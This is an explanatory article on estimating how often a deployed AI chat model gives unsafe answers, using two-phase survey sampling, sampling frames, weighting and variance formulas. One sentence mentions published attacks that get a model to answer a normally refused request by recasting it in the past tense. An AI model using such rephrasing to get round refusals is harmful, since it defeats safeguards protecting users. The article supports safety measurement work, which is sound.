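# Two-phase sampling for estimating how often an AI model fails when its possible prompts cannot be listed

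## What a failure rate is and why prompts cannot be listed

Two-phase sampling is a method from survey statistics for estimating an average when accurate measurements take much more time or money than rough ones. It can help any company with a public chat model estimate what share of the model's answers next month will be unsafe. The company does not know which prompts (the messages and instructions that reach the model) people will send, and it cannot list all the possible ones. An expert may also need several minutes to judge one answer about drug doses or breaking into a network, so the company can check only a small part of what the model produces and has to estimate the share from a sample.

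A failure rate is one kind of safety evaluation. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), from Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, defines such an evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its capabilities. It reduces this to the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" A failure rate averages the answers over many inputs.

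Before measuring a failure rate, someone has to write a rule for what counts as a failure. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks outside researchers to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, and it treats needless refusal as a failure alongside harm. The failure rate here is the share of outputs that are unsafe under a stated rule, so it excludes needless refusals. It also ignores severity, which Anthropic wants a safety evaluation to cover. A mildly wrong dose and a working recipe for a nerve agent each count as one failure, unless the evaluator keeps a separate rate for each grade of harm.

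### An average over prompts and over outputs

The input distribution is the set of probabilities with which different prompts, including the conversation so far, reach the model. Call it D. A chat model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a safe output on Monday and an unsafe one on Tuesday. Write p(x) for the probability that the output to prompt x is unsafe. The failure rate θ is then the average of p(x) over the input distribution:

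θ = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all prompts x.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls p(x) the "elicitation probability" of a prompt. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) defines the same θ as the expected value of the label (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) that an expensive and reliable judge, such as a human expert, would give.

Suppose 90% of prompts never produce an unsafe output, 9.9% produce an unsafe output one time in 10,000, and the last 0.1% do so one time in 50. The failure rate is 0.099 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.02, or about 3 in 100,000, and two thirds of it comes from the last 0.1% of prompts. If that group doubles to 0.2% of traffic, replacing harmless prompts, the failure rate rises to about 5 in 100,000 although the model is unchanged. A failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the input distribution,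 and a figure quoted without the distribution means little.

A model can respond differently to the same prompt from one run to the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, using five random seeds and four settings of "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes its likeliest next word, 5% to 12% received different labels with different seeds. Larsen attributes this to rounding in the graphics chips' arithmetic and to inconsistency in the labelling model, so not every change of label reflects a change in the tested model's response.

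Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled each prompt from a safety benchmark 100 times and found failures in about 5.5% of outputs at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature one. Broadwater concludes that the usual one to three outputs per prompt understate the risk. This is true of the chance that a particular prompt will eventually fail, but not of the average failure rate θ, which can be estimated without bias from one output for each of many randomly drawn prompts.

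For a fixed number of reviews, the best plan is to review one output per prompt. Let B be the variance of p(x) between prompts and W the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), which is the variance within a prompt. If the evaluator spends N reviews on N/k prompts with k outputs each, the variance of the estimated rate is (kB + W)/N, which is smallest at k = 1. How much a larger k increases the variance depends on the size of B relative to W. In the invented example above, ten outputs per prompt raise the variance by only about 12%. If instead each prompt either always fails or never does, W is zero, and ten outputs per prompt multiply the variance by ten.

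*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a statistical model to split the variance of benchmark scores in this way. NIST's summary, *New Report*, gives an example of a difference that the average score alone would have hidden. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables of data and the other about formal logic. On the table questions, the models were fairly consistent when given the same question repeatedly, but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic questions, the pattern was reversed.

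### Lists, frames and traffic

A benchmark is a list of prompts, so anyone can run a model on every item, and the only randomness left to sample is in the outputs. Larsen's 876 requests came from two published collections, 491 from one and 385 from the other. But these requests were chosen as ones a model ought to refuse, not sampled from what users send, so the failure rate in ordinary use can't be estimated from the list alone. A model that complies with 6% of the list could have a failure rate a thousand times lower in ordinary use.

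Keller and colleagues distinguish "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed list of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider margins of error because the listed questions are treated as only a sample from that universe. Reporting it is more honest, but it does not answer the company's question, because next month's traffic is not a universe of questions similar to a benchmark. For such cases, Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends borrowing two questions from laboratory science, which are what the experimenters actually measured and what claims that supports.

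The possible prompts are too numerous to list. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has on the order of 100,000 of them. Twenty tokens, about one sentence, can therefore form 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different sequences. Most are gibberish, but no one has a way to remove only the gibberish, and real prompts with their earlier conversation run to thousands of tokens. Calculating a failure rate from a complete list would also require D(x) for every entry.

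Survey statisticians have long studied populations that they cannot examine in full, and their terms apply here too. The population is the set of units that the estimate should describe. For the chat model, it is next month's prompts with their outputs. The sampling frame is the list or procedure that the sample comes from. A survey of a company's staff might use the payroll as its frame, and an AI developer might use a log of last month's conversations or a program that writes prompts.

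Coverage error is the gap between the inputs the frame can produce and the inputs the estimate should describe. A log, for example, misses users who have opted out of logging, homework questions from a school term that has not begun, and requests for a feature that launches next week. A larger sample from the same log does not reduce this error. People who search for prompts that break the model are a harder case, because they change what they send once they learn what works.

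Each unit in the frame has an inclusion probability, the known chance that it enters the sample. A conversation that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection represents 1,000 conversations in the final estimate. The chances may differ between conversations, but the evaluator must know them and none can be zero. Statisticians call this probability sampling. In *Boundaries of Statistical Inference*, W. Edwards Deming says its main characteristic is its use of probability theory.

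Statisticians call inference design-based when it relies on this known random selection instead of a model of the data. The approach goes back to the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman. *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations* explains that Neyman's version needs no assumption about how the quantity of interest is distributed. This is a large advantage for AI safety, because unsafe outputs may cluster in a few unusual parts of the input space, and the estimate is unbiased even if the evaluator doesn't know where they cluster or how tightly.

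However, the guarantee covers only the prompts in the frame. A random sample of last month's log supports a design-based statement about last month. To extend that statement to next month, the company has to assume that the traffic will stay much the same, which random selection cannot justify. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume in their forecasts that test prompts have the same distribution as prompts in deployment. They add that data from a trial release can partly reduce a difference between the two distributions, but not one that develops over time.

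### What plain random review costs

In the simplest design, experts review n outputs drawn at random. Suppose they find nothing unsafe. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n outputs are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. A rate higher than 3/n would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such samples, so 3/n is a one-sided 95% upper bound.

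This is the "rule of three", which Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit to Louis (1981) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who claimed zero deaths after a limited series of operations to use it, and recommended it for n above 30. At n = 30 the rule gives 10% where the exact bound is 9.5%, and the difference is negligible for the sample sizes that matter here.

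Showing that a failure is rare requires reviewing many outputs. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. If none of 1,000 random outputs is unsafe, that supports only the claim that fewer than 1 in 333 are. To support a rate below 1 in 200,000, the developer would have to review about 600,000 outputs and find no failures. Even that rate would allow 5,000 unsafe answers a day if the model gave a billion. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people.

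A sample of 600,000 outputs may well contain a failure even if the model meets the target. If the true rate is 1 in 400,000, half the target rate, the sample will contain 1.5 failures on average and has only a 22% chance of containing none. A developer who wants to allow for one failure and still claim a rate below 1 in 200,000 has to plan for about 950,000 reviews from the start.

A sample of a given size estimates the failure rate about as precisely whether the month's traffic is ten million answers or ten billion. Rao and Fuller (2017), in *Sample survey theory and methods*, recall that statisticians recognised early on that precision depends largely on the size of the sample and hardly on the fraction of the population sampled. A developer with little traffic therefore needs about as large a sample as one with enormous traffic to reach the same precision. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026),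 in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, call plain random sampling "highly inefficient" for rare failures. The figures support this, since experts spend nearly all of their time on outputs that are obviously harmless.

### Two-phase sampling and its look-alikes

Two-phase sampling is meant to save that time. In the first phase, the evaluator draws a large random sample of prompts, runs the model on them, and applies a screen, which is a quick but fallible classifier or language model, to every output. The screen's result sorts the outputs into strata, usually "flagged" and "unflagged". In the second phase, experts review a random part of each stratum, with a much larger fraction from the flagged one. The evaluator then weights the reviewed outputs to correct for the uneven selection, so that the estimate refers to the whole first-phase sample. Neyman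 published the theory in *Contribution to the Theory of Sampling Human Populations* (1938), and statisticians also call the method double sampling. In *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (1959), Deming tells the reader to draw a preliminary sample and "Classify only these sampling units, not the whole frame", before subsampling each stratum. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses the same design, in which a language model scores all the outputs and people review a stratified sample of them, with fewer reviews where the model's scores predict human ratings well.

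Two-phase sampling, which can be confused with multistage sampling, keeps the same unit throughout and measures some of the units twice, first roughly and then more accurately. Multistage sampling moves to smaller units at each step to save the labour of listing and reaching units, and it involves no rough first measurement. For example, a national survey may draw districts at random, then blocks within those districts, then dwellings within those blocks. For a chat model, the equivalent would be to draw users, then some of each user's conversations, then single answers. A developer can combine the two methods, for instance by drawing users and then conversations to build the first-phase sample, but has to account for similarities between conversations from the same user.

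A production filter resembles two-phase sampling even more closely. Many AI services run a quick check on every output and pass the suspicious ones to a slower, better check, which decides whether to block them. The order of operations is the same, but the purpose differs, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* accordingly lists testing for harmful outputs and enforcing policies in real time as separate layers. A filter is meant to stop bad outputs, and it doesn't check further any that pass the first check. Estimating the failure rate requires sending a random sample of those outputs to a reviewer, because they include the failures that the first check missed.

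*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind that is inexpensive to run and built to find misuse. After each response, Claude gives a short assessment of the conversation, including a priority score for human review. With the model Claude Fable 5, the check caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful by the stronger classifier's standard, the check would flag 78 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones. It would therefore flag about 1% of all conversations, a hundred times the true rate of 0.01%. Reviewers who went through every flag would count only 78 harmful conversations, which is too low, and they could not know by how much without also looking at unflagged conversations.

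Medical statisticians met this problem in studies of diagnostic tests, where doctors tend to order the definitive test mainly for patients whose first test was positive. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) cites Begg and Greenes (1983) for the result that ignoring this selective checking in an analysis causes "verification bias". A filter also changes what the failure rate measures, because the rate among the model's raw outputs is a different quantity from the rate among outputs that reach users after blocking. A developer who publishes either rate has to state which it is.

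## Theory of drawing a random sample from a space with no list

A company that surveys its staff knows each person's chance of selection, because the payroll lists everyone. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the standard estimator for populations with such a list. If unit i has the value yᵢ and enters the sample with probability πᵢ, the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the sampled units estimates the population total without bias.

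The Horvitz-Thompson formula does not work for a forest or a lake, where the units are points and any single point has zero probability of selection. Cordy (1993) solved this problem in *An extension of the Horvitz-Thompson theorem to point sampling* by replacing the inclusion probabilities with densities. The result also applies to prompts, even though they are not physical locations.

### Cordy's estimator and why it is unbiased

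Let z(x) be a quantity with a value at every point x of a region, such as the volume of timber per square metre. The aim is to estimate its total, the integral of z over the region. The evaluator picks n points at random. If fᵢ(x) is the probability density of the i-th point, the inclusion density is the sum of these densities:

π(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x).

As Wilhelm, Tillé and Qualité (2018), in *Quasi-Systematic Sampling From a Continuous Population*, explain, integrating π over any part of the region gives the expected number of sampled points there. Over a very small patch, this is practically the chance that the patch contains a sampled point. Cordy's estimator is

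T = z(x₁)/π(x₁) + z(x₂)/π(x₂) + … + z(xₙ)/π(xₙ).

The proof that T is unbiased takes two steps. The expected value of the i-th term is the integral of z(x)/π(x) multiplied by fᵢ(x). When the n terms are added, the densities fᵢ add up to π(x), which cancels the π(x) underneath:

E[T] = ∫ (z(x)/π(x)) · (f₁(x) + … + fₙ(x)) dx = ∫ z(x) dx.

The cancellation works only where π(x) is greater than zero, so π(x) must be positive "almost everywhere", meaning that any exceptions have a total area of zero. The quantity z must also have a finite integral and be either bounded or never negative. The points need not be independent, so a regular grid with a random starting position also gives an unbiased estimate.

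Estimating the variance also requires the integral of 1/π to be finite and every pair of points to have a positive joint density. A grid fails the second condition because its first point determines all the others, so most pairs of points can never occur together. Wilhelm and colleagues therefore constructed designs that spread the points almost as evenly as a grid but allow every pair to occur.

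To apply the theorem to a failure rate, let d(x) be the density of the input distribution at prompt x, and let y be 1 if the output is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The failure rate θ is the total of d(x)·p(x), so each sampled prompt contributes d(x)·y/π(x). If the evaluator draws n prompts independently from the traffic, π(x) is n·d(x), the contribution becomes y/n, and the estimate is the share of sampled outputs that are unsafe. The density cancels because users already send prompts in the right proportions, so the evaluator does not need to know how probable any prompt is.

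If the prompts come from another density q, each output has the weight d(x)/q(x), as in importance sampling, so the evaluator has to know that ratio.

### Bias from prompts that cannot enter the sample

Suppose π is zero on some part Z of the space. The integral in the proof then covers only the rest, and the expected estimate is θ − D(Z)·p_Z, where D(Z) is the share of traffic that falls in Z and p_Z is the failure rate there, so the expected estimate can only be too low. Most evaluators would instead report the plain share of unsafe outputs in their sample, which estimates p_C, the failure rate among the covered prompts. Its error is D(Z)·(p_C − p_Z), so it is too low if the missing prompts fail more often than the covered ones and too high if they fail less often.

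For example, suppose a log leaves out the 2% of traffic from users who have opted out. Their prompts produce an unsafe output 1 time in 100, and everyone else's 1 time in 100,000. The true failure rate is about 21 in 100,000, but a sample from the log will give about 1 in 100,000.

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test with no harmful outputs, however many prompts it uses, puts no upper bound on the rate of harm in deployment. In the extreme case, all the harm could lie in a region that the test almost never samples but that almost all user prompts come from. To get a bound, the evaluator needs an assumption that links the test distribution to the deployment distribution.

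A tiny positive π satisfies the theorem but is of little use. Suppose a generator of test prompts produces a prompt from that same 2% of traffic only once in a million draws. A sample of 10,000 prompts will then miss that region 99% of the time. If a prompt from the region does turn up and the output is unsafe, its weight of 20,000, divided by the sample size, adds 2 to the estimated failure rate, bringing it to at least 200%. The estimator is right on average over repeated samples, but any single estimate is either far too low or well above 100%.

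### Forests, telephones and prompts

Foresters have long estimated the number of trees in a forest without listing them. Chauvet, Bouriaud and Brion (2023) work through a small example in *An extension of the weight share method*, using a rectangle of 7 by 8 metres. The forester picks two points at random and measures every tree within one metre of either. The inclusion density is 2/56 per square metre, so each point represents 28 square metres. A tree enters the sample if a point lands in the circle of radius one metre around it, which has an area of 3.14 square metres, so each measured tree counts as 28/3.14, or 8.9 trees. One tree near the edge has only 3.00 square metres of its circle inside the rectangle, so it counts as 9.3 trees. They also repeated a larger version of this design 10,000 times in a simulated forest of 30,942 pines, and the average estimate of the number of trees was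 within 0.02% of the truth.

A developer who picked random moments in the month and reviewed the conversations in progress at those moments would need the same kind of correction. An hour-long conversation is sixty times as likely to be picked as a one-minute conversation, so it should get a sixtieth of the weight.

Random-digit dialling samples households without using a directory. A computer generates random telephone numbers within the ranges in use, so unlisted households have the same chance of selection as listed ones. A household with two lines is twice as likely to be selected, so it gets half the weight. Weighting cannot correct for the absence of households with no telephone, because they can never be selected.

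Horvitz and Thompson's original formula applies to prompts in principle, because prompts are strings of tokens and therefore discrete. But the formula requires each prompt's probability of entering the sample, which is tiny and unknown for almost any long prompt. Expected counts are easier to think about, as with points in a forest. Cordy's proof works with sums in place of integrals if π(x) = n·D(x) is the expected number of times prompt x appears in n draws. For a prompt with a probability of one in a trillion and a sample of a million draws, the expected count and the inclusion probability differ by less than one part in a million.

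The expected number of copies of a prompt in a sample and the probability that it appears at least once differ greatly for short, common messages. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is just "hi", a sample of a million contains about 1,000 copies, while the probability that it contains at least one is practically 1. The evaluator should therefore treat each occurrence as a separate unit, as the density version does.

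Foresters gain precision by spreading out their sample points, because neighbouring plots tend to be alike. *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2026) reviews several designs for this. The practice does not transfer to prompts, because similarity of wording is a much poorer guide to how a model behaves. For example, Kaur cites published attacks that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse by putting the request in the past tense.

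### Four frames for prompts

An evaluator can draw prompts from live traffic, logged conversations replayed to a new model, a public dataset of chats, or a model that writes them.

| Frame | What the evaluator knows about π | What the frame leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | The exact value, since the evaluator sets the selection rate | Future traffic, users exempt from logging, and models not yet released |
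| Replayed logs | The exact value for the old conversations | What users would have written in reply to the new model |
| Public chat dataset | The exact value within the dataset, but not in relation to the developer's own traffic | People who do not use the site that collected the chats, and the developer's own features and instructions |
| Generator model | At best, the generator's own probability for each prompt | Whatever the generator seldom or never writes |

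We know π most accurately for live traffic. For each request, the service can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and keep the request if the number is below 0.0001. Every request then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being kept, and the service doesn't need a list or count of the month's requests. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, also samples from a stream for its content measurements. But a developer deciding whether to release a model can't sample its live traffic, because the model has none yet.

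Replay works before release, and OpenAI has used it to forecast failures. The evaluator draws old conversations from the log, removes the last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. The selection probabilities are as good as those for live traffic, but the earlier answers in each conversation came from the old model. If the new model would have refused at the second turn, the user might never have sent the fifth message. The frame then includes conversations that would not occur with the new model and omits those that would occur instead.

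Outside researchers usually have only public datasets, such as WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations from a free site where visitors try out chat models. Kaur compared 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M with two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. A similarity score based on word frequencies averaged 0.18 between benchmark prompts but only 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A neural measure of meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. The benchmarks therefore represent ordinary use badly. Kaur points out that they could still be close to what attackers send, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check. The comparison also treats visitors to one free site as representative of all users. The developer of a coding assistant, for example, would have to compare the dataset with its own traffic before relying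 on it.

### Prompts written by a model

A prompt generator needs no user data, and a developer can use it before launch. The developer might tell a language model which topics users ask about and in what proportions, then call it 10,000 times, asking for one prompt each time. This assumes that each call is a random draw from the stated distribution.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this assumption on very simple distributions in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and called it 200 times at temperature one. It answered A every time. For each of the five uneven distributions they tried, the model gave the same answer in at least 98% of calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls and used only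 15 of the 100 numbers. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

The same model could describe the distributions well. Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, which is the share of the probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Over five tasks, the error averaged 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call, but only 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities, or a list of twenty example answers, in a single call. The lists were still not random draws, since ten lists from separate calls had almost the same answers in the same order.

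The problem grows with instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In three pairs of small open models, the average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 (Llama), from 0.20 to 0.45 (Mistral) and from 0.20 to 0.54 (Qwen). Five other instruction-tuned models missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests, but they varied a good deal. On the 1 to 100 task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer came up only 11% of the time.

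Most of these tasks had a handful of possible answers, and none involved writing a user's prompt. On five open-ended survey questions, such as one about a person's occupation, four small models gave a wider range of answers, especially when the wording of the question varied between calls. Generated prompts would probably not all be the same either. But a developer has no reason to believe that they would occur at the frequencies given in the instructions, let alone those in the traffic.

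The experiment suggests a partial remedy. The developer can set the shares of topics, languages and lengths, use a random-number generator to pick a combination, and ask the model only to write a prompt that fits it. The probability of each combination is then known, although the model still chooses the wording.

Correct shares do not guarantee good coverage. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six language models play survey respondents and answer 100 questions from each of two large US surveys. They measured the distance from each real respondent's answers to those of the most similar generated respondent, then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same figure for distances between real people. A ratio of one would mean the generated group covers real people as well as another human sample does.

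The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the other. A crude baseline, which drew each answer independently from the real answer shares, did better on both, at 1.16 and 1.25. The baseline had the advantage of being fitted to the same respondents, but the models still scored between 1.13 and 1.23 after Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the real shares on every question. The models were missing people with unusual combinations of answers. A prompt generator with the same weakness could get every topic share right and still never write, for example, a nurse's question about overdoses that mixes two languages. If failures are concentrated in prompts like that, the estimate will be too low.

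### Many answers from one conversation

So far each sampled answer has counted as a separate piece of evidence. But one conversation can contain dozens of answers, and one user can have hundreds of conversations. If a user talks the model into a dangerous role at the third turn, the answers at turns four to ten are likely to be unsafe too.

When an evaluator draws whole conversations and reviews m answers in each, the variance of the estimate is larger than for independent answers by a factor known as the design effect:

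1 + (m − 1)·ρ.

Here ρ is the correlation between answers in the same conversation. It is 0 if answers in the same conversation are no more alike than answers from different ones, and 1 if every conversation is either wholly safe or wholly unsafe. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur calculates that when ρ is only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25. With a design effect of 1.9, 10,000 answers from 1,000 conversations give about as much precision as 5,300 independent answers, and the confidence interval is 38% wider than if all 10,000 were independent.

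Benchmarks have the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which made the test as precise as one with roughly 1,000 unrelated questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%, so the correction has to be estimated from each test's data. The software library *evalci* (2026) makes this correction for tables of evaluation results.

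A sample with no failures gives no information about ρ, the correlation between answers from the same conversation. If 10,000 answers from 1,000 conversations are all safe, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 10,000 if the answers are independent and 3 in 1,000 if ρ is 1. The evaluator therefore has to take ρ from earlier data or assume a cautious value. Kaur recommends using a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between groups, instead of putting the effective sample size into the usual formula.

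A developer can avoid most of the extra uncertainty caused by similar answers within a conversation by sampling single answers instead of whole conversations. If each answer has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, two from the same conversation will rarely both enter the sample, and their similarity does not widen the interval for last month's failure rate. Similarity does matter when the developer uses that sample to predict next month's rate. For example, if a business that sends a fifth of all requests through an automated tool stops using the model or rewrites the tool's instructions, the failure rate can jump. An interval that treats last month's answers as unrelated will be too narrow to account for such a change.

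### More prompts or more outputs per prompt

Several outputs for the same prompt also form a group. Their correlation is B/(B + W), where B and W are again the variances between and within prompts. For n prompts with k outputs each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

(B + W/k) / n.

Extra outputs reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the questions' chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. For a fixed set of questions, two outputs per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more outputs can never cut it by more than two thirds. Setting the temperature to zero removes W without extra outputs, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under study. In a true/false version of the example, setting the temperature to zero also triples B.

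Whether extra outputs are worthwhile depends on what a new prompt costs. If obtaining a prompt costs c_p, and producing and reviewing an output costs c_o, the total cost is n·(c_p + k·c_o). For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest at

k = √( (W/B) · (c_p/c_o) ).

When this value is less than one, the evaluator should take one output per prompt. This is usually the case with logged traffic, where drawing a new prompt takes almost no effort and a review takes minutes of an expert's time.

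New prompts can also be expensive. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to programming tests, where someone has to write and check each new problem. In those tests, W was 0.28 times B, so generating more than one output per problem was worthwhile only if a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as an output. Five outputs per problem were optimal only if a problem cost 88 times as much as an output.

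For rare failures, W can be far larger than B. In the invented example from the previous section, where a few prompts fail one time in 50 and nearly all the others never fail, W is about 74 times B. If an expert took 20 minutes to write each prompt and 5 minutes to review each output, the best plan would use about 17 outputs per prompt and have less than a third of the variance of a one-output plan with the same budget. If each prompt always failed or never did, repeated outputs would add no information. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies can find out from a small pilot with two or three outputs per prompt, if the pilot contains some failures.

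Repeated outputs also help classify individual prompts, so a developer who wants a list of prompts to fix needs them. Larsen found that a single output from Llama 3.1 8B, drawn from any of the four temperature settings, matched the prompt's overall label only 92.5% of the time, and recommends ten outputs in that situation.

It has to be clear in the published result, too, whether prompts or responses were counted. Kaur describes a test of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 responses, but reported only how many prompts had led to such a response. The share of prompts was 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of responses, which is what a failure rate measures, could have been from 4 to 20 in 1,640.

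## How the two-phase estimate is computed

Suppose a developer has drawn 100,000 outputs at random from last month's traffic, and experts have time to review 2,000 of them. In a two-phase design, the developer uses the screen's results to decide how many reviews go to each stratum, then estimates the failure rate. The formulas below treat the sampled outputs as independent, which is approximately true if the developer samples single answers instead of whole conversations.

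### From reviews to a failure rate

The developer draws n′ outputs and runs the screen on all of them. If n′_h of them land in stratum h, the stratum's share of the sample is w_h = n′_h/n′, which estimates W_h, its share of all traffic. The developer then picks n_h outputs at random from each stratum and sends them to experts. If the experts find a_h unsafe outputs among the n_h, the estimated failure rate is

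θ̂ = Σ w_h · (a_h/n_h), summed over the strata.

Commandeur (2012), in *Sampling techniques and naturalistic driving study designs*, explains that the large sample is used to estimate the sizes of the strata and the small one to estimate their averages. In one example, a university mails 106 students a questionnaire about how long they study each week. The 46 who reply average 20.5 hours. Interviewers then survey a random 20 of the 60 who did not reply, and these 20 average 10.9 hours. Weighting the two averages by 46/106 and 60/106 gives an estimate of 15.1 hours, over five hours less than the average from the mailed replies alone.

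Giving each reviewed output a weight of n′_h/n_h, the number of screened outputs it represents, produces the same estimate. To estimate a total for the whole month, the developer multiplies this weight by the first-phase weight. If each answer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering the sample, and each flagged answer in the sample had a 1 in 3 chance of review, each reviewed flagged answer represents 30,000 answers. *Two quick survey items* points out that the product of the two chances is not quite the inclusion probability in Horvitz and Thompson's formula, because the chance of review depends on which other outputs entered the first sample. The true inclusion probability is an average over every possible first-phase sample. Nobody can calculate that average, but weighting by the product of the two chances works just as well.

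Leaving out the weights can reverse a conclusion. Lumley (2019), in *Two-phase sampling*, demonstrates this with records of 4,028 children who had a rare kidney cancer. Lumley selected every child who relapsed, every child whose local hospital had reported an unfavourable tumour type, and 379 of the remaining 3,207. Without weights, the unfavourable type appeared to lower the odds of relapse for early-stage tumours by about 30%, but a weighted analysis of the same records showed that it nearly quadrupled those odds.

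### Why a bad screen causes no bias

The estimate is unbiased even if the screen is inaccurate. The experts see a random selection from each stratum, so the expected value of a_h/n_h is the stratum's true failure share, which is its number of unsafe outputs divided by n′_h. Multiplying by w_h = n′_h/n′ cancels n′_h and leaves the stratum's number of unsafe outputs divided by n′. Adding up the strata gives the total number of unsafe outputs divided by n′, regardless of which stratum the screen put each output in. This is the failure share of the first-phase sample, and because that sample is random, its expected value is the failure rate θ.

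A screen that flags harmless outputs and misses dangerous ones therefore still gives an estimate that is right on average, if the experts review some outputs from every stratum and label them correctly (the next section covers reviewer error). But the estimate varies more from sample to sample when the screen misses many failures. Each failure the experts find among the unflagged outputs has a large weight, so finding three instead of two changes the estimate a lot.

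### The variance

The estimate can be wrong because the n′ sampled outputs contain an unusual number of failures, or because the reviewed outputs differ from the rest of their stratum. Sampling error in the first phase adds S²/n′ to the estimate's variance, where S² = θ(1 − θ) is the variance of a single safe-or-unsafe label.

For the second phase, let p_h be the failure rate in stratum h and S_h² = p_h(1 − p_h) the variance of a label there. Given the first-phase sample, the reviewed failure share has a variance of about S_h²(1/n_h − 1/n′_h), which falls to zero if the experts review the whole stratum. The estimate multiplies this share by w_h, which multiplies the variance by w_h². Let ν_h = n_h/n′_h be the fraction of the stratum that the experts review. Substituting n′_h = w_h·n′ and averaging over possible first-phase samples gives

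V = S²/n′ + (1/n′) Σ W_h S_h² (1/ν_h − 1).

Commandeur gives the same formula, following a textbook by the statistician William Cochran, with an extra correction for small populations. For planning, another version is easier to read. The total variance S² is the sum of the variance within strata, Σ W_h S_h², and the variance between them, Σ W_h(p_h − θ)². Putting this into the formula gives

V = (1/n′) Σ W_h(p_h − θ)² + Σ W_h² S_h²/n_h.

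The left-hand term comes from not knowing exactly how large the strata are, and only more screening reduces it. The right-hand term comes from not knowing the failure rates inside the strata, and only more reviews reduce it. After the reviews, the developer can estimate V by putting the observed shares into both terms, provided each stratum has at least two reviews.

### Dividing the reviews between the strata

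With n reviews to distribute, the developer can only affect the right-hand term. One more review in stratum h lowers it by about W_h²S_h²/n_h². If this amount is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a review there makes the estimate more precise. The best division is therefore the one where the amounts are equal, which means that n_h is proportional to W_h·S_h:

n_h = n · W_h S_h / Σ W_i S_i.

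Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, after Neyman's 1934 paper on sampling. Deming notes in *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* that A. Tschuprow published the equations in 1923 but, as far as Deming knew, never used them.

For safe-or-unsafe labels, S_h is largest when half of a stratum's outputs are unsafe. More reviews should therefore go to strata where the outcome is hard to predict, which are not always the strata where failures are most common. A stratum where 99% of outputs were unsafe would need the same number of reviews as a stratum of the same size where 1% were.

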